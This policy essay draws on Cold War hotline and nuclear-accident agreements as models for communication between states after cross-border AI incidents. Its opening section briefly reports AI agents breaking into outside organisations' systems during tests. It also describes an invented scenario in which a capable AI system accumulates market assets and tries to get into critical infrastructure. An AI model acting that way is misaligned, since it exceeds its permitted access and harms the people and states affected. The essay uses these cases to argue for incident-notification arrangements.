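# Cold War risk-reduction agreements as models for communication after AI incidents

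## Why look to the Cold War for ways to talk about AI incidents?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system malfunctions, is misused or compromised, or acts outside its instructions, and causes or threatens serious harm. Some incidents cross borders. A power company might find unexplained activity in its control network, or a navy might see an unmanned boat leave its course and head for one of its ships. The affected country's government might suspect a rival, since rivals do break into networks and send boats. But the cause may be an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks using software, networks or machines) that belongs to a private developer in the rival's territory, and both the developer and the rival government may be unaware of the incident.

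An incident is unexplained as long as at least one of the states concerned does not know its cause. To that state, it could be an accident or an attack. This problem was hypothetical until 2026, when AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests and, in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons for decades. Between 1963 and 1987 they made four agreements meant to stop an accident or a misread event from starting a war, and some people who work on AI policy have gone back to them. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed two of the four as models and illustrated the need with two invented scenarios. In one, an American autonomous system malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the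 US military wants the Chinese military to know that nobody intended what it is doing. In the other, China learns that a company in a third country has trained a very capable system, which has begun to accumulate assets on the world's stock markets and to try to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. The scenarios call for different kinds of communication, because the American officers would have to persuade a sceptical listener about their own system, whereas the Chinese officials would have to pass on news about someone else's, perhaps within minutes.

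### The basic terms

In a *notification*, one state tells another, unasked, that something has happened or is about to happen. For example, a navy might warn its rival that it has lost control of a drone before the drone appears on the rival's radar. A *clarification* answers another state's question about what an event was and whether anyone intended it. The drone's owner might reply to an inquiry that the aircraft lost its radio link and had no orders to approach. A state can only notify others of events it has noticed, and it may first learn of an event when another state requests clarification.

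*Misattribution* means blaming an event on an actor who did not cause it, or treating an accident as a deliberate act. A government would make both mistakes if it accused its neighbour's intelligence service of an intrusion that was caused by a runaway commercial AI agent. The *threshold* is the agreed level of seriousness at which a notification is due. For example, two states might agree that an uncontrolled AI agent in a hospital network meets the threshold but a chatbot giving bad advice does not.

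A *confidence-building measure* is an arrangement that makes a rival's conduct easier to understand without limiting its weapons. For example, a 1988 US–Soviet agreement, summarised in Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before it launches an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, but does not limit the number of launches.

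### Slow messages in October 1962

The first of the four agreements came directly out of the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 22 October President John Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island. For six days he and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, bargained by letter while their forces stood on alert.

The two governments had poor means of exchanging letters. The Soviet embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a Western Union messenger, and Ruhl quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who remembered praying that the man would "not stop to chat on the way with some girl". In Moscow, a Soviet messenger carried Khrushchev's letters to the American embassy, where the staff translated them and cabled them to Washington in pieces.

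The letter of 26 October is the best-documented case. To resolve the crisis, Khrushchev (1962) proposed in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* that his ships would carry no arms to Cuba and the United States would promise not to invade, which would remove the need for Soviet military specialists on the island. According to the source note in the U.S. Department of State's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, the letter reached the U.S. embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., or 9:43 a.m. in Washington. The embassy's telegram is marked 7 p.m., or noon in Washington, so translation probably accounts for only about the first two hours of the delay. The State Department received the first section at 6 p.m. and the last at 9 p.m. Washington time. The text reached the White House at 9:15 p.m., eleven and a half hours after the embassy received the letter.

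Kennedy's crisis committee, the ExComm, had met at 10 that morning, seventeen minutes after the letter reached the embassy. Its members did not know about the offer. According to the U.S. Department of State record, Kennedy told them that only an invasion or a trade would get the missiles out. The chronology by Chang and Kornbluh (1998), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, adds that he increased low-level flights over Cuba from two a day to one every two hours and told the State Department to prepare a civil government for the island in case of an occupation. The same day, Fidel Castro ordered Cuban gunners to fire on every American aircraft over the island. Kennedy was weighing an invasion while the Soviet proposal to avoid one was already in his own embassy, though nobody can know whether an earlier delivery would have changed any of this.

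By the next morning the offer had changed. At 9 a.m. Washington time on 27 October, Radio Moscow began broadcasting a new message in which Khrushchev also wanted American missiles out of Turkey. The full text appeared on a White House news ticker at 11:03, so the public broadcast was more than nine hours faster than the confidential route. Both leaders then turned to public channels to save time. The White House gave Kennedy's reply directly to the press that evening, and Khrushchev announced on the radio on 28 October that he would dismantle the missiles. Kennedy (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, answered the broadcast because the official text had still not reached him. The White House released that answer at 4:35 p.m., more than seven hours after Khrushchev's announcement.

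Radio was fast but everybody could listen, and part of the settlement had to stay secret. Most of the ExComm thought that openly trading away the missiles in Turkey would split NATO. Kennedy therefore sent his brother Robert to assure Dobrynin privately that those missiles would be removed, and kept this secret even from some ExComm members. The two men later gave conflicting accounts of what Robert Kennedy had said, including whether he had threatened military action, as Chang and Kornbluh record. The leaders needed to exchange messages quickly, confidentially and in writing, and neither the radio nor the private meeting allowed all three.

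In another incident on 27 October, the main danger was misattribution, because the Soviet Union could have mistaken an accident for the start of a nuclear attack. Late that morning, an American U-2 spy plane on an air-sampling flight from Alaska strayed over Soviet territory through a navigational error. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters, which seem to have carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, took off to meet it. The U-2 got out without a shot being fired. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that such a plane "could be easily taken for a nuclear bomber" (quoted in Unredacted's *Document Friday*, 2010).

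Around noon a missile brought down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet commanders on the island had decided to fire without orders from the Kremlin, but the ExComm assumed that the Kremlin had ordered the attack to raise the stakes. Chang and Kornbluh say Soviet and Cuban officials revealed who had made the decision only much later; one Soviet general claimed responsibility in 1987. Four days before the attack, the ExComm had decided to destroy the responsible missile site if it had evidence of hostile Cuban action, but Kennedy held back. Of the episodes from 1962, this one looks most like an AI incident, because the government that was blamed had not given the order and presumably did not know about the firing until it was over. A faster line to Moscow would have helped only after the Kremlin had found out what its officers had done.

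Official channels also failed in two smaller episodes. Dobrynin told Robert Kennedy on 23 October that as far as he knew there were no missiles in Cuba. His answer was apparently honest but false, because his government had never told him about them. On 27 October the Americans realised that the Soviets did not know exactly where the quarantine zone lay and tried to tell them through the United Nations, but the Soviet representative there refused to accept the information.

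### The four agreements

After the crisis, officials were concerned first with the speed of communication, but also with how accidents might be misread. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller describes an American working paper of 12 December 1962 on how accident, miscalculation or failed communication could lead to war. It warned that "sudden and unexplained changes in the military situation" could set off a rapid and disproportionate response, especially during a crisis, when officials are quick to see intent behind an accident. It proposed a direct link between the two capitals, an idea diplomats had raised without result as early as 1958. This time Moscow accepted within four months, and three further agreements followed over the next 25 years.

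| Agreement | Date | Problem it addresses | Who talks to whom | What they must say | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 20 June 1963 | Slow and unreliable messages between leaders in a crisis | The two heads of government | Nothing in particular; either may send a message, or not | Yes, as of January 2020 |
| Accidents Measures Agreement | 30 September 1971 | A nuclear accident, or an unknown object on a warning system, that looks like an attack | The two governments, by hotline when the matter is urgent | Immediate notice of an unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects on warning systems, where there is a risk of nuclear war; advance notice of missile launches beyond the launching side's territory towards the other | Yes, as of January 2020 |
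| Incidents at Sea Agreement | May 1972 | Dangerous manoeuvres when warships and military aircraft meet | Commanders on the spot | Recognised international signals when ships manoeuvre close together; a warning when submarines are exercising nearby | Yes, as of January 2020 |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | 15 September 1987 | The lack of a dependable route for regular official notices | A centre in Washington and a centre in Moscow | The notifications that other agreements require, such as notice of ballistic missile launches | Yes, as of January 2020 |

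The status of each agreement comes from Russia Matters and dates from January 2020, two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An agreement can also remain in force on paper after the parties have largely stopped using it. The 2020 information is therefore weak evidence of where the agreements stand in October 2026.

The four agreements do three separate jobs, though people tend to call them all "hotlines". One job is to carry urgent messages. This is all the hotline does, and neither leader is obliged to use it. If it had existed on 26 October 1962, Khrushchev's offer need not have taken the working day to get from the embassy to the White House. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers also carry messages, but mostly scheduled and technical ones, and their founding agreement gives them no role in managing a crisis.

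The Accidents Measures Agreement adds an obligation to send a message at all. A government that has just had an embarrassing accident is tempted to keep quiet and hope nobody noticed, even if it has a good communication line. A duty to notify at least makes silence a breach of the agreement. It also forces the parties to agree in advance on a threshold for reporting, since otherwise nobody can tell when the duty applies. Such a rule would be useful for an event like the stray U-2 flight over Soviet territory, although the 1971 text focuses on nuclear detonations and warning systems and might not have covered it.

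Risk-reduction agreements are also meant to prevent encounters that would require an urgent message. The Incidents at Sea Agreement prohibits captains from simulating attacks on the other side's ships or interfering with its formations, and requires them to signal their intentions directly to each other. In October 1962, the US Navy used grenade-sized depth charges against a Soviet submarine, according to Unredacted. The crew had to decide what the explosions meant, and no message between Kennedy and Khrushchev could have reached them in time to help.

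Proposals for AI mix these jobs, sometimes without saying so. Ruhl's title refers to a hotline, but he also wants the United States and China to sign an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modeled on the 1971 agreement, perhaps with advance notice of major training runs. This would oblige each government to notify the other, which is much harder to negotiate than a telephone line, and a government might agree to the line without accepting the obligation.

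Anyone who wants to borrow from this history has to ask how well each agreement worked when something went wrong. The evidence is patchy, because governments classify most of their crisis messages and, as Ruhl concedes, nobody can rerun the Cold War without the hotline. They also have to ask which features two rival states could reuse for an unexplained AI incident, when the people who know the cause may work for a company and not for either government.

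## How did the Moscow–Washington hotline work, and what did it do in crises?

The hotline began in 1963 as a pair of teleprinters, machines that print text typed at the far end of a telegraph circuit. It carried no speech, although films often show it as a red telephone. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) required each government to keep its end working continuously and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. Miller dates the start of service to 30 August 1963, ten weeks after the signing.

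The two governments reserved the link for use "in time of emergency" and did not define an emergency. An American working paper of December 1962 had advised against listing the situations in advance and gave only one example, a military crisis developing too fast for normal diplomacy.

### How a message travelled

The main circuit was a telegraph line from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki that could carry messages both ways at once. A radio circuit through Tangier, Morocco, served as the backup, and the operators also used it for their own technical messages. The United States paid the rent on the cable between Washington and London, the Soviet Union paid for the stretch between Helsinki and Moscow, and they split the rent on the rest equally.

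The line needed encryption because it ran through four foreign capitals. The United States sold the Soviet Union four sets of encoding equipment. Each government prepared tapes with the keys for the messages it would send and gave them to the other government's embassy in its own capital, for use at the other end of the link.

Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and the recipient translated each message. Each side needed machines that could print the other's language, so the two governments exchanged four sets, with a year's supply of spare parts, free of charge. The memorandum contains no timetable for tests and leaves the operating instructions to the agencies that run the link. According to *Hot Line*, a web page by The Liberty Incident that collects the messages of 1967, the link carried only an annual exchange of New Year's greetings until June of that year.

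The memorandum gives no reason for choosing text over speech, but later exchanges suggest some. A leader on the telephone hears an interpreter's version once and has to answer within seconds, whereas advisers can debate a printed message and translators can go back to the original. When a Soviet message on 10 June 1967 seemed to threaten military action, Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson, an American expert on the Soviet Union, checked the Russian text to make sure it contained the word "military".

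Written messages could also be misread. President Lyndon Johnson's first hotline message to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was addressed to "Comrade Kosygin". Thompson explained in his recollections, reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, that the American operators had apparently asked the operators in Moscow how to address the premier. Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end that day, later told Thompson that the Russians had wondered whether the president was making fun of them.

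The American terminal was in the Pentagon. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara learned this during the 1967 crisis, he had the line extended to the White House. A translator first gave the president a sight translation of a Russian message, then produced a rough version and finally an official one. According to the source notes in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, Moscow transmitted one message at 6:07 p.m. Washington time on 6 June. The American terminal received it at 6:10, Johnson had it at 6:15, and the official translation was ready at 6:38.

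Surviving records show how long seven of the Soviet messages took to reach Johnson. The quickest took eight minutes and the slowest 43, with a median of 16. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962 had taken eleven and a half hours. By 1967, people were causing more of the delay than the equipment was. American messages usually took less than eight minutes to transmit, but they were sent four to 38 minutes after Johnson approved them.

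On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add satellite circuits to the hotline. The same day they signed the Accidents Measures Agreement, which names some nuclear emergencies in which they should use the link. The circuits began operating only in January 1978. An agreement of 17 July 1984 added facsimile machines, which were working by 1986. According to the official commentary on the *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984), these were much faster than teletype and could also send maps, charts and drawings. At that stage the hotline consisted of two satellite circuits and one telegraph cable. A dedicated computer network followed in 2007, and Washington and Moscow have been able to exchange email over it since 1 January 2008.

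### The war of June 1967

War broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours on 5 June 1967. The United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides, and each had forces in or near the eastern Mediterranean. They had not used the hotline during the weeks of rising tension before the war. On the first morning, the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, still used ordinary channels to send a message to the Soviet foreign minister at 5:25 a.m. Washington time.

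Kosygin sent the first substantive message over the hotline, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. It arrived at 7:59 a.m. on June 5, 1967. Discover LBJ's *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM* records that McNamara telephoned Johnson at 7:57 to say that Kosygin wanted to speak to him. The Soviet side asked more than once when the president would be physically at the machine. Johnson approved his reply at 8:47, promising to use his influence to end the fighting and welcoming Kosygin's assurance that he was doing the same.

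By 10 June the two sides had exchanged twenty messages, nine Soviet and eleven American. Many concerned a ceasefire, and some show that a fast link between leaders does little to improve communication within a government. On the morning of 6 June Johnson asked Kosygin to support a United Nations resolution that called for a ceasefire and a prompt withdrawal. Kosygin did not reply for more than eight hours. Meanwhile his representative in New York, Nikolai Fedorenko, accepted a ceasefire without any withdrawal, a worse result for Moscow's Arab allies. Thompson thought the Americans would probably have accepted the earlier wording, but they were delighted with Fedorenko's concession, and that evening Johnson used the hotline to hold Kosygin to it. Thompson thought the Russians had "suffered from a communications problem" between Moscow and New York.

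### The message about USS Liberty

On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked USS Liberty, an American naval research ship, off the Egyptian coast. The first American reports did not identify the attackers. The commander of the US Sixth Fleet declared them hostile and ordered armed aircraft from two carriers to defend the ship.

An Egyptian or Soviet officer who saw those aircraft approaching could easily have concluded that the United States was entering the war. Two days earlier, Johnson had complained in *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* that the Soviet press and radio were accusing the United States of taking part in the aggression. The Jewish Virtual Library reprints telegrams and notes that record the morning almost minute by minute.

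| Washington time, 8 June 1967 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 a.m. | Unidentified jets attack the Liberty; torpedo boats follow about twenty minutes later |
| 9:11 | The Pentagon's command centre hears of the attack by telephone |
| 9:20 | The Sixth Fleet's commander reports that he has ordered eight armed attack aircraft, with fighter cover, to defend the ship |
| 9:39 | He authorises the pilots to use force, "including destruction as necessary" |
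| 10:14 | The American defence attaché's office in Tel Aviv reports that Israel admits the attack, calls it an error and apologises |
| 10:15 | A State Department official telephones the Soviet chargé d'affaires in Washington to say that the aircraft are going only to investigate |
| 10:40 | The Sixth Fleet recalls the aircraft |
| 11:00 | Johnson approves a hotline message; the official tells the chargé that the attackers were Israeli |
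| 11:17 | The American terminal sends the message; Moscow receives it at 11:24 |
| 12:20 p.m. | Moscow sends Kosygin's reply; Johnson has it at 12:30 |

Johnson told Kosygin that Israeli forces had apparently torpedoed the Liberty in error and that aircraft from the carrier Saratoga were flying to the scene. He wrote that "investigation is the sole purpose of this flight" and asked Kosygin to make sure the "proper parties" knew. Kosygin replied in one sentence that he had received the message and had immediately passed it on to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser.

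Two American officials were pleased with the exchange. Walt Rostow, Johnson's special assistant, wrote to him the same day that it was "one reason the link was created". In November 1968, Thompson called it a very successful use of the hotline and said that it "made a big impression on the Russians". Both judgements come from the American side, and Thompson gave his seventeen months after the event. Kosygin's reply shows that he received the explanation and acted on it, but not whether he believed it or whether the aircraft had alarmed anyone in Moscow or Cairo.

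The timing also makes it hard to credit the message with preventing a clash. The Sixth Fleet had ordered the aircraft back 37 minutes before the American terminal sent the message. The Soviet chargé had heard the same explanation over an ordinary telephone more than an hour before Kosygin did, though it is unclear how soon the chargé's report reached Moscow. The hotline's contribution was to deliver the explanation directly to the Soviet premier in the president's name. Kosygin could then vouch for having received it when he passed it to Nasser.

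Johnson's explanation was not quite accurate. Martin, in *Telegram From the Commander of the Sixth Fleet (Martin)*, had told the pilots they could destroy the attacking forces if necessary to protect the Liberty, so their orders were to defend the ship, not merely to investigate. Some of the aircraft also came from a second carrier that Johnson did not mention. The White House drafters may not have known the details of the orders, or they may have thought "investigate" would sound less threatening. If the pilots had opened fire, Kosygin would have had a false written assurance from the president. The message succeeded but still caused a small confusion. Kosygin took "Liberty" for a type of ship, and a State Department official telephoned the chargé to correct the mistake.

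Another message that morning probably did more to prevent a disaster. Until Israel admitted the attack, American pilots had permission to destroy an unidentified attacker close to the coast of a country at war. An Israeli officer told the American naval attaché in Tel Aviv that Israel had attacked the ship by mistake, and the fleet recalled its aircraft 26 minutes after the attaché's office sent its report. The recall order includes no reason, but the fleet was probably responding to the Israeli admission. Rusk told the Israeli ambassador that the speed of this notification "may have avoided very serious consequences". But two days later, according to State Department records, Under Secretary of State Eugene Rostow told the ambassador that the United States could find "no satisfactory explanation" for the attack.

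Of the exchanges in the hotline's record, the one about the Liberty comes closest to clarifying an unexplained incident. The US government saw that the Soviets might misread an event and explained it before they asked. But Johnson was describing aircraft that his own navy commanded, not a private company's AI agent, and the facts still came through slightly wrong.

### The Soviet warning of 10 June

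Two days later Kosygin used the same link to make a threat. Israel was still fighting in Syria, and the Soviet leaders seemed to care more about the Syrians than they had about the Egyptians. In a message sent at 8:48 a.m. Washington time, Kosygin wrote that if the fighting did not stop "in the next few hours", the Soviet Union would make its own decision, and that this might bring the two powers "into a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". He proposed to warn Israel that the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", including military ones.

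Johnson had the translation at 9:05 and spent most of the next three hours in the White House Situation Room. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, remembered people speaking in the lowest voices he had ever heard in such a meeting. Some of them worried that the Russians were testing them and that too polite an answer would look like a retreat. Johnson nevertheless sent a calm reply at 9:39. He told Kosygin that the United States had pressed Israel for a ceasefire and that, according to the Israelis, the firing was believed to have stopped.

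Kosygin's answer left Moscow five minutes later. He wrote that Johnson's information was wrong, that Moscow had uninterrupted contact with Damascus, and that Israel was advancing on the city with aircraft, artillery and tanks. He added that the American embassy in Syria could surely confirm this. The Americans had no way of reaching the Syrian government, and Helms was looking for friendly countries that still had diplomats in Damascus. Johnson's advisers suspected that the Israelis were still advancing. At ten o'clock Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach reminded the Israeli ambassador that Washington had passed Israel's assurance on to the Russians, and warned him that American credibility would suffer if it was wrong. The ambassador denied that Israel was moving on Damascus.

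The hotline carried this disagreement quickly but gave neither side a way to settle it. Help came from the televised Security Council proceedings in New York, which showed that Israel had promised to accept whatever ceasefire arrangements the UN's General Odd Bull proposed. One of Johnson's advisers included this promise in the next reply. Miller points out that Israel had by then finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. The fighting died down before noon.

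Johnson had also used the Sixth Fleet to send Moscow a message. While he was out of the room, McNamara suggested turning the fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, and Helms observed that the Soviet submarines shadowing it would report the change of course to Moscow at once. Johnson agreed when he returned. The American records don't show whether this threatening move or his conciliatory teleprinter messages affected Kosygin more.

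Miller's conclusion that the hotline intensified the crisis at this point seems too strong. Kosygin's threat raised the tension, and he could have made it through an ambassador or over the radio. He had set a deadline of hours, and the hotline brought the threat to Johnson within minutes and let him reply 51 minutes after Moscow sent it.

### India and Pakistan, October 1973 and Afghanistan

There is far less evidence from the later crises. During the India–Pakistan war of 1971, when Moscow favoured India and Washington favoured Pakistan, President Richard Nixon sent the Soviet leadership a hotline message that his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had helped to draft. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that it was meant "to keep up the pressure". In it, Nixon warned that little time remained to avoid "consequences neither of us want". The message did not clarify an ambiguous event.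 Miller, who quotes both men, reports no Soviet decision that it changed.

The American commentary printed with the 1963 memorandum confirms that the hotline was used again during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, but not who used it or what for. The most alarming Soviet message of that war seems to have come by another route. On 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Nixon that the Soviet Union might act alone if the United States would not join it in enforcing a ceasefire between Israel and Egypt. That night Washington raised the alert level of its forces around the world. By the usual account, Dobrynin read Brezhnev's letter to Kissinger over the telephone. The commentary neither confirms nor contradicts this, so the route is much less certain than those of the 1967 messages.

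If the usual account is right, the two governments bypassed the hotline at the most dangerous moment between them since 1962. The message need not have been slower as a result, because Dobrynin had a working relationship with Kissinger by 1973, and a telephone call across Washington takes no longer than a teleprinter message from Moscow. The episode suggests that by then the hotline was one fast channel among several, and that leaders did not automatically use it in a crisis.

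After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to send a protest that he called the toughest message of his presidency. Soviet troops stayed for nine more years. There was little misunderstanding for the hotline to clear up, because Carter knew the Soviet Union had invaded deliberately.

| Crisis | Was the hotline used? | For what | Known effect |
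|---|---|---|---|
| June 1967 | Yes, twenty messages | Ceasefire diplomacy, the Liberty explanation, the Soviet warning | Quick answers; Kosygin passed the Liberty message to Nasser |
| India–Pakistan, 1971 | Yes | American pressure on Moscow | None established |
| October 1973 | Yes, according to the American commentary | Not stated; Brezhnev's letter of 24 October probably came through Dobrynin | None established |
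| Afghanistan, 1979 | Yes, according to Carter | An American protest | No Soviet withdrawal |

The public record contains one clear case in which a leader used the hotline to explain a military movement that his rival might have misread, though there may be others in the archives. The 1967 messages are unusually well documented, partly because the Liberty Incident site's creator appealed for their release under the US Freedom of Information Act.

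### The case for cheap insurance

Despite this mixed record, Miller defends the hotline as an "insurance policy" that governments need to have in place before they know whether they will want it. He takes much of this reasoning from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that leaders may have no means of quick communication in a crisis unless someone has provided them beforehand. A link that is ready in advance could help leaders avoid a war, or limit or end one that had begun. Building one also shows each side that the other takes the danger seriously. Miller quotes Desmond Ball, who wrote in 1991 that the costs of an improved hotline were "virtually insignificant". Many governments seem to agree that hotlines are worth the money, since more than a dozen pairs of states, including the United States and China, have set up their own.

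Ball argued for an improved hotline because the existing one was not built to survive a nuclear exchange, and he thought it would therefore fail when it was needed to help end one. A Harvard group had made much the same complaint in 1983. This weakness matters less for uses like Johnson's on 8 June 1967, when nobody had attacked the communications.

The objection about threats is partly right. Kosygin in 1967, Nixon in 1971 and Carter in 1979 all used the hotline to put pressure on the other side, and Miller accepts that a dishonest leader could use it to deceive. But a threat that arrives early and in the sender's own words can be less dangerous than one that arrives late and garbled. The possibility of deception is harder to answer. According to a 2014 Chatham House report that Miller quotes, hotlines work only if each side trusts the person at the other end to want the crisis resolved,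 and such trust is scarce in the crises for which governments build hotlines.

Speed can also do harm. A leader who is writing to another leader every half hour may stop listening to everyone else. Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon, whom Miller cites, found that in June 1967 the most senior officials took no account of an important meeting between diplomats because news of it was moving through slower channels than the hotline. Johnson's Liberty message had a related problem, since its firm assurance about the aircraft did not match their orders. Waiting another half hour might have made the message more accurate, but it would have been even less useful as a warning.

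On balance, Miller's argument holds up on the cost of having a link but is weaker on what the link delivers. The comparison with insurance fails here because an insurer owes money once the house has burned down, while a hotline helps only if a leader decides to write, knows enough to write something true, and has a reader willing to believe it. The 1963 memorandum secured only the wires, the codes and delivery to the head of government.

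## What did the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement require, and was it followed?

The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 obliges the two governments to write to each other in certain emergencies. It came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the negotiations on nuclear missiles that had begun in 1969. The delegations were both worried about accidental war, so they set up two working groups, one to improve the hotline and the other to work out what the governments should tell each other after a nuclear incident.

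### What the articles require

The treaty has nine short articles, reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971). In Article 1, each side promises to maintain and improve its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons. The promise is weak because each side improves its safeguards only "as it deems necessary" and the treaty provides for no inspections.

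Article 2 contains two stronger duties. The parties must notify each other immediately of "an accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The owner of the weapon must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it without causing damage.

Because the article covers "unexplained" incidents as well as accidents, a government can report that something has happened while it is still finding out what, without admitting anything. If the article covered only accidents, a government would have to finish its investigation before it knew whether it had a duty to write, and its message would amount to a confession. The duty also falls on both parties, so a government that merely observed a suspicious flash would have to report it too.

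Article 3 requires each side to notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or related communications. Again, this applies only where the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that fears an attack therefore has to contact the suspected attacker. The reply might be reassuring, but the sender would also reveal what its radars can detect and when they have stopped working.

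Article 4 requires each side to give advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other side, but it sets no minimum notice period. Since 1987, *Protocol I* (copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists) has required both sides to send these notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

In other unexplained nuclear incidents, Article 5 requires each side to act in a way that reduces the chance of the other misinterpreting its actions. Each side may also inform the other or ask it for information, but the article doesn't require a reply. Under Article 6, the parties mainly use the hotline for urgent messages and may use any channel for the rest. They also agree to consult about carrying out the treaty and possible amendments. The treaty has no end date.

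Articles 2 and 3 require notification only when an event "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". The treaty does not define this risk or name anyone to assess it, so in practice each government decides for itself whether it must notify the other.

Some filter on which alerts to report was unavoidable. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conference calls that American command posts held to assess signals from their sensors. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine calls and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. If each of those 147 had required a message, the United States alone would have sent Moscow about two a week, and Soviet officials would soon have stopped reading them carefully. Only four events in those eighteen months led to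 the next level of call, a "threat assessment conference", which included senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Leaving the decision to the sender is a weakness because most false alarms look harmless afterwards. A government that realises within minutes that its computer was wrong can conclude that there was never any risk of war, and it then has no duty to tell its rival about an embarrassing failure.

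### Six coded messages

The treaty did not say how a government should draft, translate and approve a notification when it might have only minutes. On 30 September 1976 the two sides signed a protocol that replaced drafted messages with codes. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) includes the protocol's text as an attachment. Under the protocol, a government sends a short hotline message made up of the word ATOM and a number. Each government holds the full text for each number, so neither has to translate the message before acting on it.

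| Code | Situation | What the full text adds |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorized or other unexplained incident may involve a nuclear detonation | Details will follow |
| ATOM 222 | Missile warning systems have detected unidentified objects | The sender requests urgent clarification and promises more information |
| ATOM 333 | Something has interfered with warning systems or related communications | The sender requests urgent clarification and promises more information |
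| ATOM 444 | A missile without a nuclear weapon has failed in flight, and the other side could misread its path | Details will follow |
| ATOM 555 | There has been an unexplained nuclear incident, and the sender might misread the recipient's actions | The sender requests urgent clarification and promises more information |
| ATOM 666 | There has been an unexplained nuclear incident, and the recipient might misread the sender's actions | Details will follow |

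The protocol also filled two gaps in the treaty. Article 4 applies only to planned launches, while ATOM 444 covers test missiles that veer off course. The protocol also strengthened the right to ask for information. A government that receives ATOM 222, 333 or 555 must urgently send whatever appropriate information it has about the situation, though it might still honestly reply that it knows nothing.

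The codes took effect on 30 March 1977. The Department of Defense estimated that a short message could reach Moscow within five minutes if the president approved it during an emergency conference call. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the protocol may have been entirely secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013. Until then, outsiders who judged the 1971 agreement by its published text may not have known how the two governments intended to use it.

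### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The agreement's first good test came at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. Colonel William Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. The Pentagon's command centre telephoned Odom and connected him to a threat assessment conference. A radar on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed. The radar had detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

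Of the American alarms, this one fits Article 3 best, because a missile warning system had detected an unidentified object. ATOM 222 existed for such an event. But the officer on duty decided not to start NUCFLASH, the higher-level call that would have brought in Brzezinski and the defense secretary. A hotline message needed the president's approval, directly or through one of his most senior officials, so Moscow could hardly have heard about the object before those officials did. Even if they had been on the line, the five minutes needed to send a message would have used up all the time Odom thought he had left. No message about this alarm is known.

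Five weeks later, on 9 November, screens at several American command posts showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian headquarters that watches for missiles, were running a test with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data got into the live warning display. Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, without him on board. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. In an often-told story, Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter about 2,200 incoming missiles, but researchers have since disputed whether the story belongs to this alarm.

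Accounts also differ on how far the alert went. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), which briefed American diplomats at NATO, said that all commands identified the data as false in less than six minutes, and denied that any strategic nuclear unit had moved towards a higher alert. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says that American bomber and missile forces were on full alert.

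Article 3 probably did not require a message this time, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing and the "missiles" existed only in a computer. Article 5 fits better, since Soviet observers could have misread the sudden departure of fighters and a flying command post as preparation for war. But Article 5 makes informing the other side optional, and it is debatable whether a computer fault is a "nuclear incident".

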